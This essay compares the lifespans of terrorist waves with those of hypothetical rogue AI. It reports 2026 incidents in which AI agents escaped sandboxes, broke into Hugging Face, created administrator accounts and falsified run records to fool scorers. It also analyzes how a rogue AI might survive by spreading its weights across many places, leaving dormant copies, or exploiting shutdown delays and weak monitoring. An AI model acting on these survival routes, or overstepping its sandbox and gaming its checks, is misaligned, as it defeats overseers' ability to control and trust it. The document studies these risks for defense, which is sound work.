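Millington mainly objects that Rapoport never settled what a generation is. Rapoport cited scholars who say generations last 15 or 30 years, but he didn't explain why his own last about 40 years. Millington found that the main source for this figure in Rapoport's 2022 book seems to be the Bible.

Rapoport also gave conflicting accounts of who keeps a wave going. In a 2022 interview, he said it was people born at roughly the same time who stay active for more than forty years. But in 1999 he wrote that very few active terrorists reach 30. If people join at 20 and leave by 30, the generation that witnessed the triggering event can sustain a wave for only about ten years.

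A forty-year wave therefore needs new recruits throughout, which conflicts with the rest of the theory. Anyone who joins at 20 in the second half of the wave was born after the event that supposedly inspired it. For example, a 20-year-old who joined the Somali group al-Shabaab in 2024 was born in 2004, 25 years after the Iranian Revolution. Many of these later recruits are the same age as the first members' children, who, according to the theory, should not want to join.

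The anti-colonial wave has the same problem. Most of its violence came at least 25 years after the Treaty of Versailles, when someone who had been 20 in 1919 was at least 45. Rapoport's answer was that later events can revive a wave, as the Second World War did for this one. That is plausible, and it would also explain how young people born after the first event join. But if new events can renew a wave, it has no natural length, and the theory no longer predicts when it should end.

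The explanation of how waves end also changed. Most versions give aging the largest role, but the 2022 book links the ends of the first three waves to the peace settlement of 1919, the end of the European empires and the collapse of the Soviet Union, respectively. If these events ended the waves, the aging of a generation may have had little to do with it.

Wilson (2022), in *A Century-and-a-Half Look at the Waves of Global Terrorism*, adds an event that Rapoport overlooked, the Russian Revolution. It gave radicals a real revolutionary state to support and drew many of them away from anarchism, an effect that would not have depended on their age.

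Some of Millington's objections are weaker. He asks how generations could have a fixed length when life expectancy in France rose from 45 years in 1900 to 79 a century later. But much of that increase came from fewer deaths in childhood, so a 20-year-old in 1900 could expect to live well past 45. Millington also calls the theory unfalsifiable. This is true of the theory as a whole, because Rapoport kept adjusting it, but evidence could contradict particular versions. The version in which a single generation stays active for forty years already conflicts with what Rapoport wrote about terrorists' ages.

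Rapoport died in February 2024, while Millington's article was still under review, so he never replied to it. Millington seems to have shown that the mechanism is poorly worked out, but not that the waves don't exist. Rasler and Thompson's data contain at least one clear rise and fall, for left-wing groups, which needs an explanation even if aging isn't the right one.

### The forecast that the religious wave would end by 2025

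Soon after the September 11 attacks, Rapoport estimated that the religious wave had 20 to 25 years left if it followed the pattern of earlier waves. In 2004 he wrote that it could disappear by 2025, and he repeated this in 2013 and 2017. By 2026 the wave had lasted 47 years, longer than the 40 to 45 years he counted for each of the first three.

The wave had not disappeared by the start of 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Forecasting the Fifth Wave* (2025) reports each ideology's share of terrorist attacks worldwide, using records from the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center. Its "jihadist" category covers al-Qaida, the Islamic State, their affiliates and local groups with similar beliefs. Iran-backed groups, such as Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis in Yemen, are in a separate category.

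| Year | Jihadist groups | Iran-backed groups | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39.4% | 4% | 57% |
| 2022 | 36.7% | 4% | 59% |
| 2023 | 41.3% | 12% | 47% |
| 2024 | 40.3% | 26% | 34% |

The jihadist share of attacks looks flat only because attacks by Iran-backed groups increased so much after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Among all other attacks, the jihadist share rose from 41 percent in 2021 to 54 percent in 2024.

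Attack counts also understate jihadists' share of the killing. From 2018 to 2024, Hezbollah carried out 953 rocket attacks that killed 46 people. Over the same years, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan killed 1,952 people in 77 suicide bombings. The Islamic State's core organization in Syria and Iraq killed or wounded 17,924 people, and al-Shabaab 16,318.

Al-Shabaab is an affiliate of al-Qaida, which Rapoport described in 2002 as apparently destroyed. He expected that no country would risk hosting al-Qaida again. His forecast for al-Qaida therefore failed sooner than his forecast for the wave.

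A defender of the theory could reply that waves contract slowly and that the religious wave may already be past its peak. Attack counts can't settle this, because a few large groups can carry out many attacks long after people have stopped founding new groups. Wessel found that the number of active groups of all kinds fell after 2016, but mergers also lower that number without reducing the violence. Four jihadist groups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, merged to form Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, and six in Syria formed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham.

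The number of religious groups has never been a good guide to the strength of the religious wave. Rapoport wrote in 2016 that this wave was deadlier than the New Left wave but produced fewer groups. He puts the number of active groups at about 200 in the 1980s, most of them from the earlier wave, and at forty in the 1990s. Forty seems too low, since Jones and Libicki's list shows an average of more than 14 new groups a year between 1968 and 2000. The study he cites is about group formation, so he may have confused new groups with active ones.

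Ten years before the forecast end date, The Strategist's *Fifth wave terrorism* (2015) gave several reasons why the wave might last longer. Religious communities are good at passing beliefs from parents to children, the step that the theory predicts will fail. The Islamic State was training children as fighters, and older extremists in Australia had recruited younger ones. Religious groups had also achieved few of their political aims, whereas anti-colonial groups lost their purpose once the empires withdrew.

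An article in Small Wars Journal puts more weight on weak governments. Military coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left gaps in government control that jihadist groups quickly filled, and corruption and open borders helped them expand. This explanation doesn't require a worldwide generational wave and is close to Parker and Sitter's view that terrorism depends on local opportunities.

Rapoport wrote in 2016 that the invasion of Iraq had revitalized Sunni terrorism and might prolong the wave. That may well be true, but he didn't say for how long, so his forecast of when the wave would end became almost impossible to disprove.

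### Proposals for a fifth wave

Researchers began looking for a fifth wave long before the fourth was due to end. In about 2007, Jeffrey Kaplan proposed that the fifth wave would consist of groups that break away from the wider world and try to build a pure society. Kaplan's model was the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, which withdrew into the wilderness and used rape as a characteristic tactic. Anthony Celso later added Boko Haram and the Islamic State, but both are jihadist groups, so they fit the fourth, religious wave at least as well.

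Jeffrey Simon and Jerrold Post each suggested a wave of lone attackers who are connected and radicalized through the Internet. However, a wave in Rapoport's sense needs a shared cause, and acting alone is a method that people with very different beliefs have used. Louis Beam, an American white supremacist, recommended it in 1992, and the jihadist writer Abu Musab al-Suri did so in 2005. An article in Small Wars Journal makes the same objection to counting cyberterrorism or nuclear terrorism as a wave.

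Small Wars Journal's leading candidates for a fifth wave are Iran-backed groups and a continuation of the religious wave, but a continuation would not be a new wave. The case for Iran-backed groups rests largely on one war. Hezbollah carried out 1,409 of their 2,266 attacks in 2024, and Israel has since badly weakened both Hezbollah and Hamas. Iran-backed groups also depend heavily on Iran, whereas earlier waves spread through many countries without a central sponsor.

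Far-right terrorism fits the theory better, because it has a recognizable cause and has appeared in several countries. Rapoport implied in a 2021 article that a far-right wave had begun, but he rejected the idea in his 2022 book, partly because far-right violence in Europe had emerged during the religious wave's last decade and no earlier wave had started that way. That reason is hard to reconcile with his own dates, which have the religious wave starting in 1979, while the New Left wave was still active.

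Wilson reports that Rapoport also doubted there was a far-right wave because 72 percent of European far-right groups last no longer than a year. But about the same share of all groups on the longest lists fail in their first year, and Rapoport believed that New Left groups were short-lived too, so the figure isn't evidence against a far-right wave. A better reason for doubt is that most of the European far-right groups have only three or four members. Wilson also asks whether forty-year waves can continue at all when social media shortens attention spans.

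Millington suspects that researchers find signs of a fifth wave partly because they expect one in the early 2020s and look for it. Some kind of terrorism is nearly always increasing somewhere, so they can usually find something that seems to fit.

### Evidence that would refute the theory

The claim that terrorism comes in waves would be wrong if new groups of each type formed at a steady rate, or if their numbers peaked in different decades in different countries. Testing this requires yearly counts of new groups by type and country since the 1880s. Rapoport wrote in 2016 that the theory still needed this work, and that good estimates were possible even for the first two waves.

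Researchers could use police and court records to test whether a single generation sustains a wave. If it does, the average age of people arrested for belonging to the wave's groups should rise by nearly a year every year, whereas it should stay roughly constant if new recruits keep replacing older members. An average age that stayed in the twenties from 1980 to 2020 would rule out the single-generation explanation for the religious wave.

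Researchers could use the same records to test whether children inherit the cause, by comparing the rate at which people who were about 20 in 1979 joined jihadist groups with the rate among people born after that year. Both generations would have to come from the same countries, because a civil war can produce many recruits whatever their parents believed. If the younger generation joined at least as often, the fifth step of the mechanism would be wrong.

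The claim that waves last about forty years needs a fixed deadline. The longest of the earlier waves lasted about 45 years, and a religious wave of that length would end in 2024. A generous allowance of ten years for the invasion of Iraq would move the deadline to 2034. If people in several regions are still founding jihadist groups then as often as they did in the early 2000s, the forty-year pattern will have failed. Even a wave that ended on time would add little support, because the pattern comes from only three completed waves, and Rapoport's 2022 book describes one of them, the New Left, as effectively over within fifteen years.

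## How long AI systems have operated outside human control so far

Rapoport's theory covers more than a century of attacks, while the record of AI systems acting outside human control comes almost entirely from 2026. The longest episode with known dates lasted about ten weeks. There is still no confirmed case of a rogue AI in the full sense, meaning a system that keeps acting outside the control of its developers, its operators and the authorities.

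The systems in these episodes are AI agents, which are models that work through a task step by step using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each as a separate agent, so an episode may involve one agent or hundreds.

### Episodes from 2026

The best-documented episode is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board and attacked outside systems. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, examined the agents'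 messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four other incidents between July 30 and September 9. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

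| Episode | AI instances | Time before detection | What ended it | Attempts to keep itself running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized messages and internet access at OpenAI, May 12 to July 5 | Unknown | About 2 weeks, but 54 days before OpenAI acted decisively | OpenAI took the affected service offline | None reported |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 8 to 13 | About 1,200 on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack | Hugging Face: 4 days at most; OpenAI: 11 days | Most agents stopped on July 12 for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 | None found; some agents ended their own runs |
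| Attack on OpenAI's own systems, July 13 to 19 | Unknown | 6 days | OpenAI stopped the tests | None reported |
| Internet access during OpenAI training, September 20 | One | 15 minutes | OpenAI stopped the run about 2.5 hours after the alert | None reported |
| Four incidents at Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |

### Dating the July break-in

How long the July episode lasted depends on which event counts as its start, as it does for a terrorist group. Hugging Face dates the attack from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues place the first successful intrusion early on July 11, which makes the attack about two days long. If the activity in May and June belongs to the same episode, the episode lasted 68 days, from the first message on May 12 to the alert on July 19.

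There is a good case for treating the two message boards as one episode. OpenAI shut down the service that hosted the first board on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later, and by July 8 agents had built a new one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model involved had been in training while the first board existed. Deleting the messages therefore didn't remove anything the model had learned from using them.

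The activity also outlasted the individual agents. The agent that started the July board concluded that its task was impossible, then passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

Nobody fully knows what ended the main attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The researchers think an outside process probably killed these runs, because the agents had not mentioned that their budgets were about to run out together. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so the agents' biggest setback seems to have been accidental. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents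 the next day, agents on the board turned back to OpenAI's systems.

### Whether the agents tried to survive

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited information about, or access to, the program that scored their tests. Eighty-nine cited solutions or records of other agents' work, and 21 cited helping other agents, but self-preservation was not among the reasons listed.

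This evidence is only moderately good. The researchers did not have time to check the sorting in detail, and they say the model that did it is often unreliable. The sorting also covered only the reasons for joining one attack. An agent that joined to improve its test score might still resist a shutdown if it learned of one, but none of these agents seems to have faced that choice.

The agents' behavior supports the same conclusion, though. Some of them risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One still had a very large budget when other agents persuaded it to stop early, and it called the sacrifice "rational" in its written reasoning. Another promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. It reasoned about wasting its remaining budget, which is at most a faint sign that it preferred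 to continue.

The agents did try to preserve access and information. They backed up their notes in case their virtual computers reset, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. These steps served their tasks, but they would be just as useful to a system trying to survive.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

The July test gave agents unusually strong incentives to break the rules. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were probably impossible. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses for customers. In a later experiment, it found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary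 commercial agents escape control, and all of the 2026 incidents above began in training or testing.

The observed cases also all began with an assigned task. An agent cheating on a test has no use for a stolen password once the test is over, but a system with a lasting aim of its own would still have a use for it. The observed durations could therefore underestimate how long such a system would last.

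The record includes only the cases people noticed, which could bias estimates of duration in either direction. Suppose someone has a 20 percent chance of noticing an escaped agent on any given day. They will notice 20 percent of escapes that last one day and 89 percent of those that last ten, so the known cases will be longer on average than all cases. But if a careful agent has only a 1 percent chance of being discovered each day, it has a 55 percent chance of going unnoticed for 60 days, and the record would then miss some of the longest escapes.

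The agents are unlikely to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered doing so, but none did. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had run. The cases they found were small experiments in which the agents were apparently trying to fool the automatic scorer, but the same skill could delay people in detecting them.

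METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The five rows in the table have too many unknowns to calculate how long these episodes usually last, but researchers could do so if the logs included start and end times.

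In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That may be too pessimistic about warnings in general, since OpenAI's monitors caught another escape within two months, though that agent seems to have made no effort to hide.

### Tests of self-copying and self-funding

To survive without its developer, a model would need a copy of its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior), computers to run them on, and a way to keep those computers. The UK AI Security Institute tested the abilities this requires separately in *RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it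 had such a chance in nine groups.

Requiring at least one success in ten attempts is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds 6.7 percent of the time will meet it half the time if attempts are independent. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weakly protected weights. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests then rose from 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute still thought models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and the July agents were clearly much better at some of the component skills.

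A model's success rate on separate steps can be a misleading guide to whether it will complete the whole task. If copying itself takes four steps and the model has a 60 percent chance at each, it completes all four only 13 percent of the time. If it can try each step ten times, it almost always succeeds. Its chances therefore depend heavily on whether a failed attempt exposes it. In July, failed attempts often didn't expose the agents. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Most failed, but the agents kept going until they found a way in.

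There is less evidence on whether a model could earn enough to pay for its own computing. If a server able to run one copy rents for $20 an hour, the copy would have to earn $480 a day to keep running. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Newer models would probably do better, but a shop inside the developer's office is much easier to run than a business that has to hide who owns it.

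A model could avoid paying for computing power by stealing it. The July agents took over another customer's rented sandbox and ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers for free. But they used those machines to run commands, while the models stayed on OpenAI's hardware. The thefts that OpenAI describes involve credentials, code and data, not model weights. A large model also needs specialized chips, which are scarcer than ordinary servers, and their owners are more likely to notice unauthorized use.

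In the best-known experiment on whether models will copy their weights to external servers, which Apollo Research published in 2024, the "weights" were a dummy file and the server was part of the test. The result shows that a model may attempt to copy itself in some circumstances, but not that the copy would have run. Some reports nevertheless give the impression that models have already escaped. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists copying weights to external servers among the things that AI systems can do, and draws on laboratory experiments as well as real deployments.

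### How quickly a developer can stop a run

As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can regain control by stopping the run. OpenAI's experience suggests that this takes longer than one might expect.

The first delay was in deciding to act. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the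 agents breached Hugging Face.

Once OpenAI acted, complete shutdown took ten days, even though all the known copies were on computers it controlled. It began stopping the tests on July 19 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything that used the main model's family. On July 29 it shut down one more version that it had since discovered.

After July, OpenAI told staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Forkast attributes the delay to the shutdown system, so the delay isn't evidence that the model resisted. The journalist Jeremy Kahn concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second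 time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1 after pausing work on them for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Together with the September alert and the 30-minute rule, this would have ended the run about 46 minutes after the escape instead of 165. Nearly all of those 46 minutes is time for people to notice the problem and decide what to do. OpenAI eventually aims to automate the shutdown for severe cases.

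A bill in the US Congress would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Such a law would do little about models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. OpenAI expects open models to soon match its July agents' abilities.

### Emergency response beyond the developer

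If a model had spread to computers around the world, no single company could stop it. Vermeer (2025), in RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three last resorts. Governments could shut down the global internet, detonate nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. Vermeer found that the available tools might not work. The internet shutdown and the pulse would also do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect.

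Later proposals focus on acting before that point. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, suggest a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behavior appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases with measurable harm or at least three warning signs at once, such as deception and unauthorized acquisition of resources. The July break-in is hard to place on this scale because it began in a controlled test and did harm outside it. The institute also ran two crisis exercises, which revealed a gap in people's understanding of what losing control of an AI system could lead to.

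*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes how to respond once an incident has begun. The proposal applies only where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so none of the 2026 episodes seems to qualify. It divides the response into containment, which cuts the system off from the computers, networks and power it needs, and neutralization, which removes the threat before anyone restores those resources. The measures range from isolating particular machines to shutting down power grids.

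Gruetzemacher recommends containing deliberate and accidental losses of control differently. If an AI system deliberately works against human control, the authorities should escalate their response step by step and keep restrictions in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If control is lost by accident, for example because many agents interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers should interrupt the process, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. The circuit-breakers can reset quickly because accidental incidents should stop once the connection between the systems is broken.

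The July episode has features of both categories. It looks accidental because the agents showed no general aim of escaping human control, but they adapted to each barrier as an adversary would. When OpenAI broke their connection on July 5 by taking the message board offline, they had a new connection running about a day after the tests resumed. A circuit-breaker that reset as quickly as the tests resumed would have given them the same opportunity.

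## Whether a rogue AI would be short-lived or durable

The 2026 episodes are too few and too brief to show how long a rogue AI would last. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes a full escape as still hypothetical. Any forecast therefore has to be based on something with a longer record. Terrorist groups are one candidate, because they too have to hide from the authorities while getting money and equipment.

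Several authors have compared rogue AI with terrorists, insurgents or hostile states. None of them uses data on how long such groups survive, and no other published study seems to either. Because the comparison is an analogy, a trait that helps human groups survive is evidence about a rogue AI only if the reason it helps would also apply to software.

### Existing comparisons

*Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a note on how human terrorists might use AI, ends by discussing AI as a possible "terrorist" in its own right. It adds that such a system wouldn't necessarily have an ideological motive. A system without one would fall outside the usual definitions of a terrorist group, which require a political aim.

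In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners and profiled rogue AI with a method that security analysts use to describe hackers. One of their two profiles describes an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself. The other describes an agent that an institution deploys deliberately and that gradually does more than anyone intended, while staff check its work less. This second agent lasts because people find it useful, so it has little in common with a terrorist group.

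*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises RAND ran in 2025, in which participants, many of them current or former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. The scenario begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players wanted very different responses depending on who was to blame. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China, and thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks against a rogue AI. A rogue AI might therefore gain time because governments suspected each other.

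*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might not work on a powerful rogue AI, because threats of punishment rely on the adversary weighing consequences as people do. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, suggesting that hardened infrastructure and credible containment plans would make an AI less certain that a takeover could succeed. Both could be right, since an AI that doesn't fear punishment may still avoid plans that are likely to fail.

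### What counts as one rogue AI

How long a rogue AI lasts depends on which of at least three units is measured. An instance is one running agent. A model is everything that runs on the same weights. A lineage is an escaped copy and all the copies and modified versions that descend from it.

The model is a poor unit for measuring survival, because the same weights may also be running for millions of ordinary customers, and perhaps for the defenders. Instances are easier to count, but a lineage can last for years even if every instance in it is short-lived. Suppose defenders shut down each copy at a rate of 10 percent a day, so that a copy lasts ten days on average. If copies multiply more slowly than that, the lineage is certain to die out. If they multiply faster, and nothing limits their number, the standard model of a growing population gives

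chance of dying out = (shutdown rate ÷ copying rate)^(number of copies at the start)

With a copying rate of 12.5 percent a day, the results are:

| Copies at the start | Average life of a copy | Chance that the lineage ever dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 80% |
| 10 | 10 days | 11% |
| 30 | 10 days | 0.1% |

But if defenders raised the shutdown rate slightly, from 10 to 13 percent a day, all three lineages would be certain to die out.

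*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, into an isolated network. Individual copies often failed to break into a machine, but the worm kept spreading because other copies could keep trying.

The formula assumes that defenders find each copy separately. If one discovery exposes all of them, thirty copies are no safer than one.

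Deciding when a rogue AI's lineage has ended would be as hard as deciding whether a splinter group is a new organization. The July agents, for example, resumed another model's intrusion but ran on different weights.

### Size, bases and allies

Size is the best-supported predictor of survival for human groups. For a rogue AI, the relevant measure of size is the number of separate places that hold the weights and have the hardware to run them, not the number of agents. One running set of weights can serve many agents at once, so a thousand agents may depend on a single data center and all stop when someone unplugs it.

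Growth also exposes a human group and an AI in different ways. A group that recruits risks letting in an informer. An AI that expands uses more chips and electricity, which show up on someone's bill. Copying a large model also creates a lot of network traffic, which defenders might notice. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, doubt that defenders would, citing several data thefts, including the Anthem breach and the 2024 AT&T leak, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without anyone noticing in time.

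For a rogue AI, the equivalent of a terrorist group's base countries would be data centers under different governments. The advantage of having several bases should carry over well, because software moves much faster than people. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. However, a remote province that could shelter a guerrilla army for decades has few of the chips that a large model needs. Most of those chips are in countries with capable governments. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that smaller wars could make a rogue AI harder to detect and contain, but it calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses. If wars do help a rogue AI, it is probably because they distract governments and stop them from sharing information.

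A state sponsor could supply the hardware a rogue AI needs. But Carter found that human groups with a safe haven were more vulnerable to being destroyed by force, and a government that hosted a rogue AI would likewise know exactly where the machines were. It could also hand over one copy for study and keep another. The unintentional protection that Dubber and Lazar describe is more likely. They expect states to build autonomous cyberweapons, including systems that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government. A state that lost control of such a weapon might deny that it existed, which would delay everyone else's search for it.

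For human terrorist groups, each additional ally is associated with a noticeably lower risk that the group will end. An AI would gain little from allying with copies of itself, since they could do only what it could already do. Human helpers would be more useful because they can pass identity checks, sign leases and repair machines, but they could also inform the police. Other AI models might be useful partners, but nobody could enforce agreements between them, as is also true of terrorist groups. Defenders could also pose as a friendly AI more easily than a police officer can pose as a jihadist.

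### Religious commitment, leader removal and aging

Social services and a clear identity may help religious groups last by attracting followers, which a rogue AI may not need. But religious groups also seldom leave terrorism for politics, and the same could be true of an AI whose goal left no room for compromise.

Applying the data on terrorist groups directly to a rogue AI would be misleading. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's sample, groups had a 6.4 percent chance of ending each year, and police or military force accounted for about three-tenths of the endings. If a rogue AI could neither enter politics nor splinter, and faced only the risk from force, its yearly risk would be about 1.9 percent and its average life about 53 years. But the 1.9 percent reflects how well police forces find people, not how well engineers find software. An AI with a limited task might also finish it and stop, as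 many groups seeking policy change seem to have done.

Removing a leader should matter much less for a rogue AI than for a terrorist group. Secrecy may keep a terrorist group from preparing a successor, but any copy of an AI can replace another as soon as it exists. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, imagines human insurgents gaining part of this advantage by using deepfakes to invent a leader whom no security force could kill. The closest equivalent to a leader in an AI network is an agent that coordinates the others, and another copy could take over its job. The lack of a leader also makes it harder for defenders to arrange a surrender. Turkey could ask Öcalan to end the PKK's war, but a rogue AI may have no copy whose order to surrender the others would obey.

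Software becomes outdated, though it doesn't grow old as a generation of militants does. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the average doubling time since 2019 at seven months. At these rates, an escaped model that never improved would after two years face new models that could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long. Its risk of ending could therefore rise with age, as Blomberg and colleagues expected for terrorist groups.

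The model could try to keep up by training a better version of itself or by moving its project to a newer model. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that a rogue AI can't be sure its successor will share its goals unless it solves the alignment problem, which human researchers have not solved for their own systems. It may therefore have to choose between falling behind and risking a successor that works against it. The militants Rapoport described faced a similar problem when their children didn't take up the cause.

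### Arguments for a short life

A rogue AI needs working hardware whenever it runs. A terrorist who loses a safe house can hide elsewhere, but a large model can't run without suitable chips. Gruetzemacher lists five things a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, power, factories, and robots for physical work. The best reply is that it doesn't have to operate worldwide to survive. Gruetzemacher accepts that some of the five may be enough on their own in one area, and Vermeer doubts that even shutting down the internet would fully work, because the network has so many redundant routes.

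Bollinger and colleagues identify a related weakness in the most capable agents, which increasingly depend on heavy computing while they reason. Most of that computing passes through a few cloud companies, so the researchers consider traffic to these companies the most reliable place to look for a rogue agent. Monitoring this traffic works against agents that use a model through a provider. They acknowledge that it doesn't work against a model running entirely on a private machine. The AI-driven worm in the experiment needed only a single graphics chip.

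A rogue AI would also have no sympathetic population to hide it, fund it or join it, and nearly everyone who discovered it would have reason to report it. But it could pay people who didn't know whom they were working for, and steal what a human group would have to ask for. It may also need supporters less, since human groups rely on them mostly for food, shelter and recruits.

Copies of one model share its flaws, so an attack that works on one should work on all of them. Dubber and Lazar suggest feeding such agents corrupted data or luring them into decoy networks where researchers can study them. The usual counterargument is that the copies would come to differ. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), copies that hide better or earn more money would outlast and replace the others. This could happen only if copies changed and later copies inherited the changes. Copies that change may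 also stop cooperating, so an AI that became diverse enough to survive a shared flaw would be more likely to splinter, which was the most common ending for terrorist groups in Jones and Libicki's data.

Defenders would have AI of their own, probably better models and far more computers to run them on. This may be the strongest reason to expect a rogue AI to be short-lived, but it holds only if defenders can keep their systems running. An emergency shutdown of data centers would stop the defenders' AI along with the rogue one. Defenders would also have to watch every network, including neglected ones, because a rogue AI needs only a few unwatched networks to survive.

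One argument that a rogue AI would be short-lived is now much weaker. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long, because they lost track of long tasks and adapted badly to obstacles. The July agents, however, got around one barrier after another. The report also noted that models had shown the ability to persist only in laboratory settings. That is still true of copying weights, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported no attempts at self-replication except those prompted by a test.

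### Arguments for a long life

A rogue AI's clearest advantage over a terrorist group is that a model can be copied in hours, while a militant takes years to raise and train. Dubber and Lazar describe a system that splits its weights across machines in many countries and stores each part several times, so that the rest of the network can replace whatever defenders destroy. They argue that defenders could never be sure they had found every fragment. But they concede that a model spread over slow, unreliable connections would run poorly, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. Until then, an AI that scattered itself widely enough to be safe from defenders might be too slow to do much.

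An AI could also wait. Metz writes that impatience is often deadly for insurgents, who have to stay fed and motivated during a long war. A stored copy of an AI needs neither. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on many devices, which would start up again once the authorities relaxed their restrictions. This would make its lifespan even harder to measure than that of ETA, which had long pauses, because no amount of silence would prove that the AI had ended.

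However, a dormant copy earns no money, learns nothing and becomes more outdated every month. Something also has to wake it. A program that watches for the right moment has to keep running, which can reveal the copy, while a fully inactive file runs only if somebody opens it. In the meantime, people may unknowingly destroy the copy when they replace old computers or erase disks.

Terrorist groups lose members who change their minds or accept a deal with the authorities. An AI may have no such defectors, and none of the July agents is known to have alerted a human.

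A captured copy of a rogue AI could be more useful than any defector from a terrorist group. It contains the information the other copies had when it was made, and researchers can question it thousands of times, resetting its memory after each attempt. The players in the RAND exercises wanted to be able to capture and analyze a rogue model quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection. The copy's answers might be false, and it would have no record of where the others went after they separated, but studying it would show defenders how the others were likely to react.

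### The chance that one of many attempts lasts

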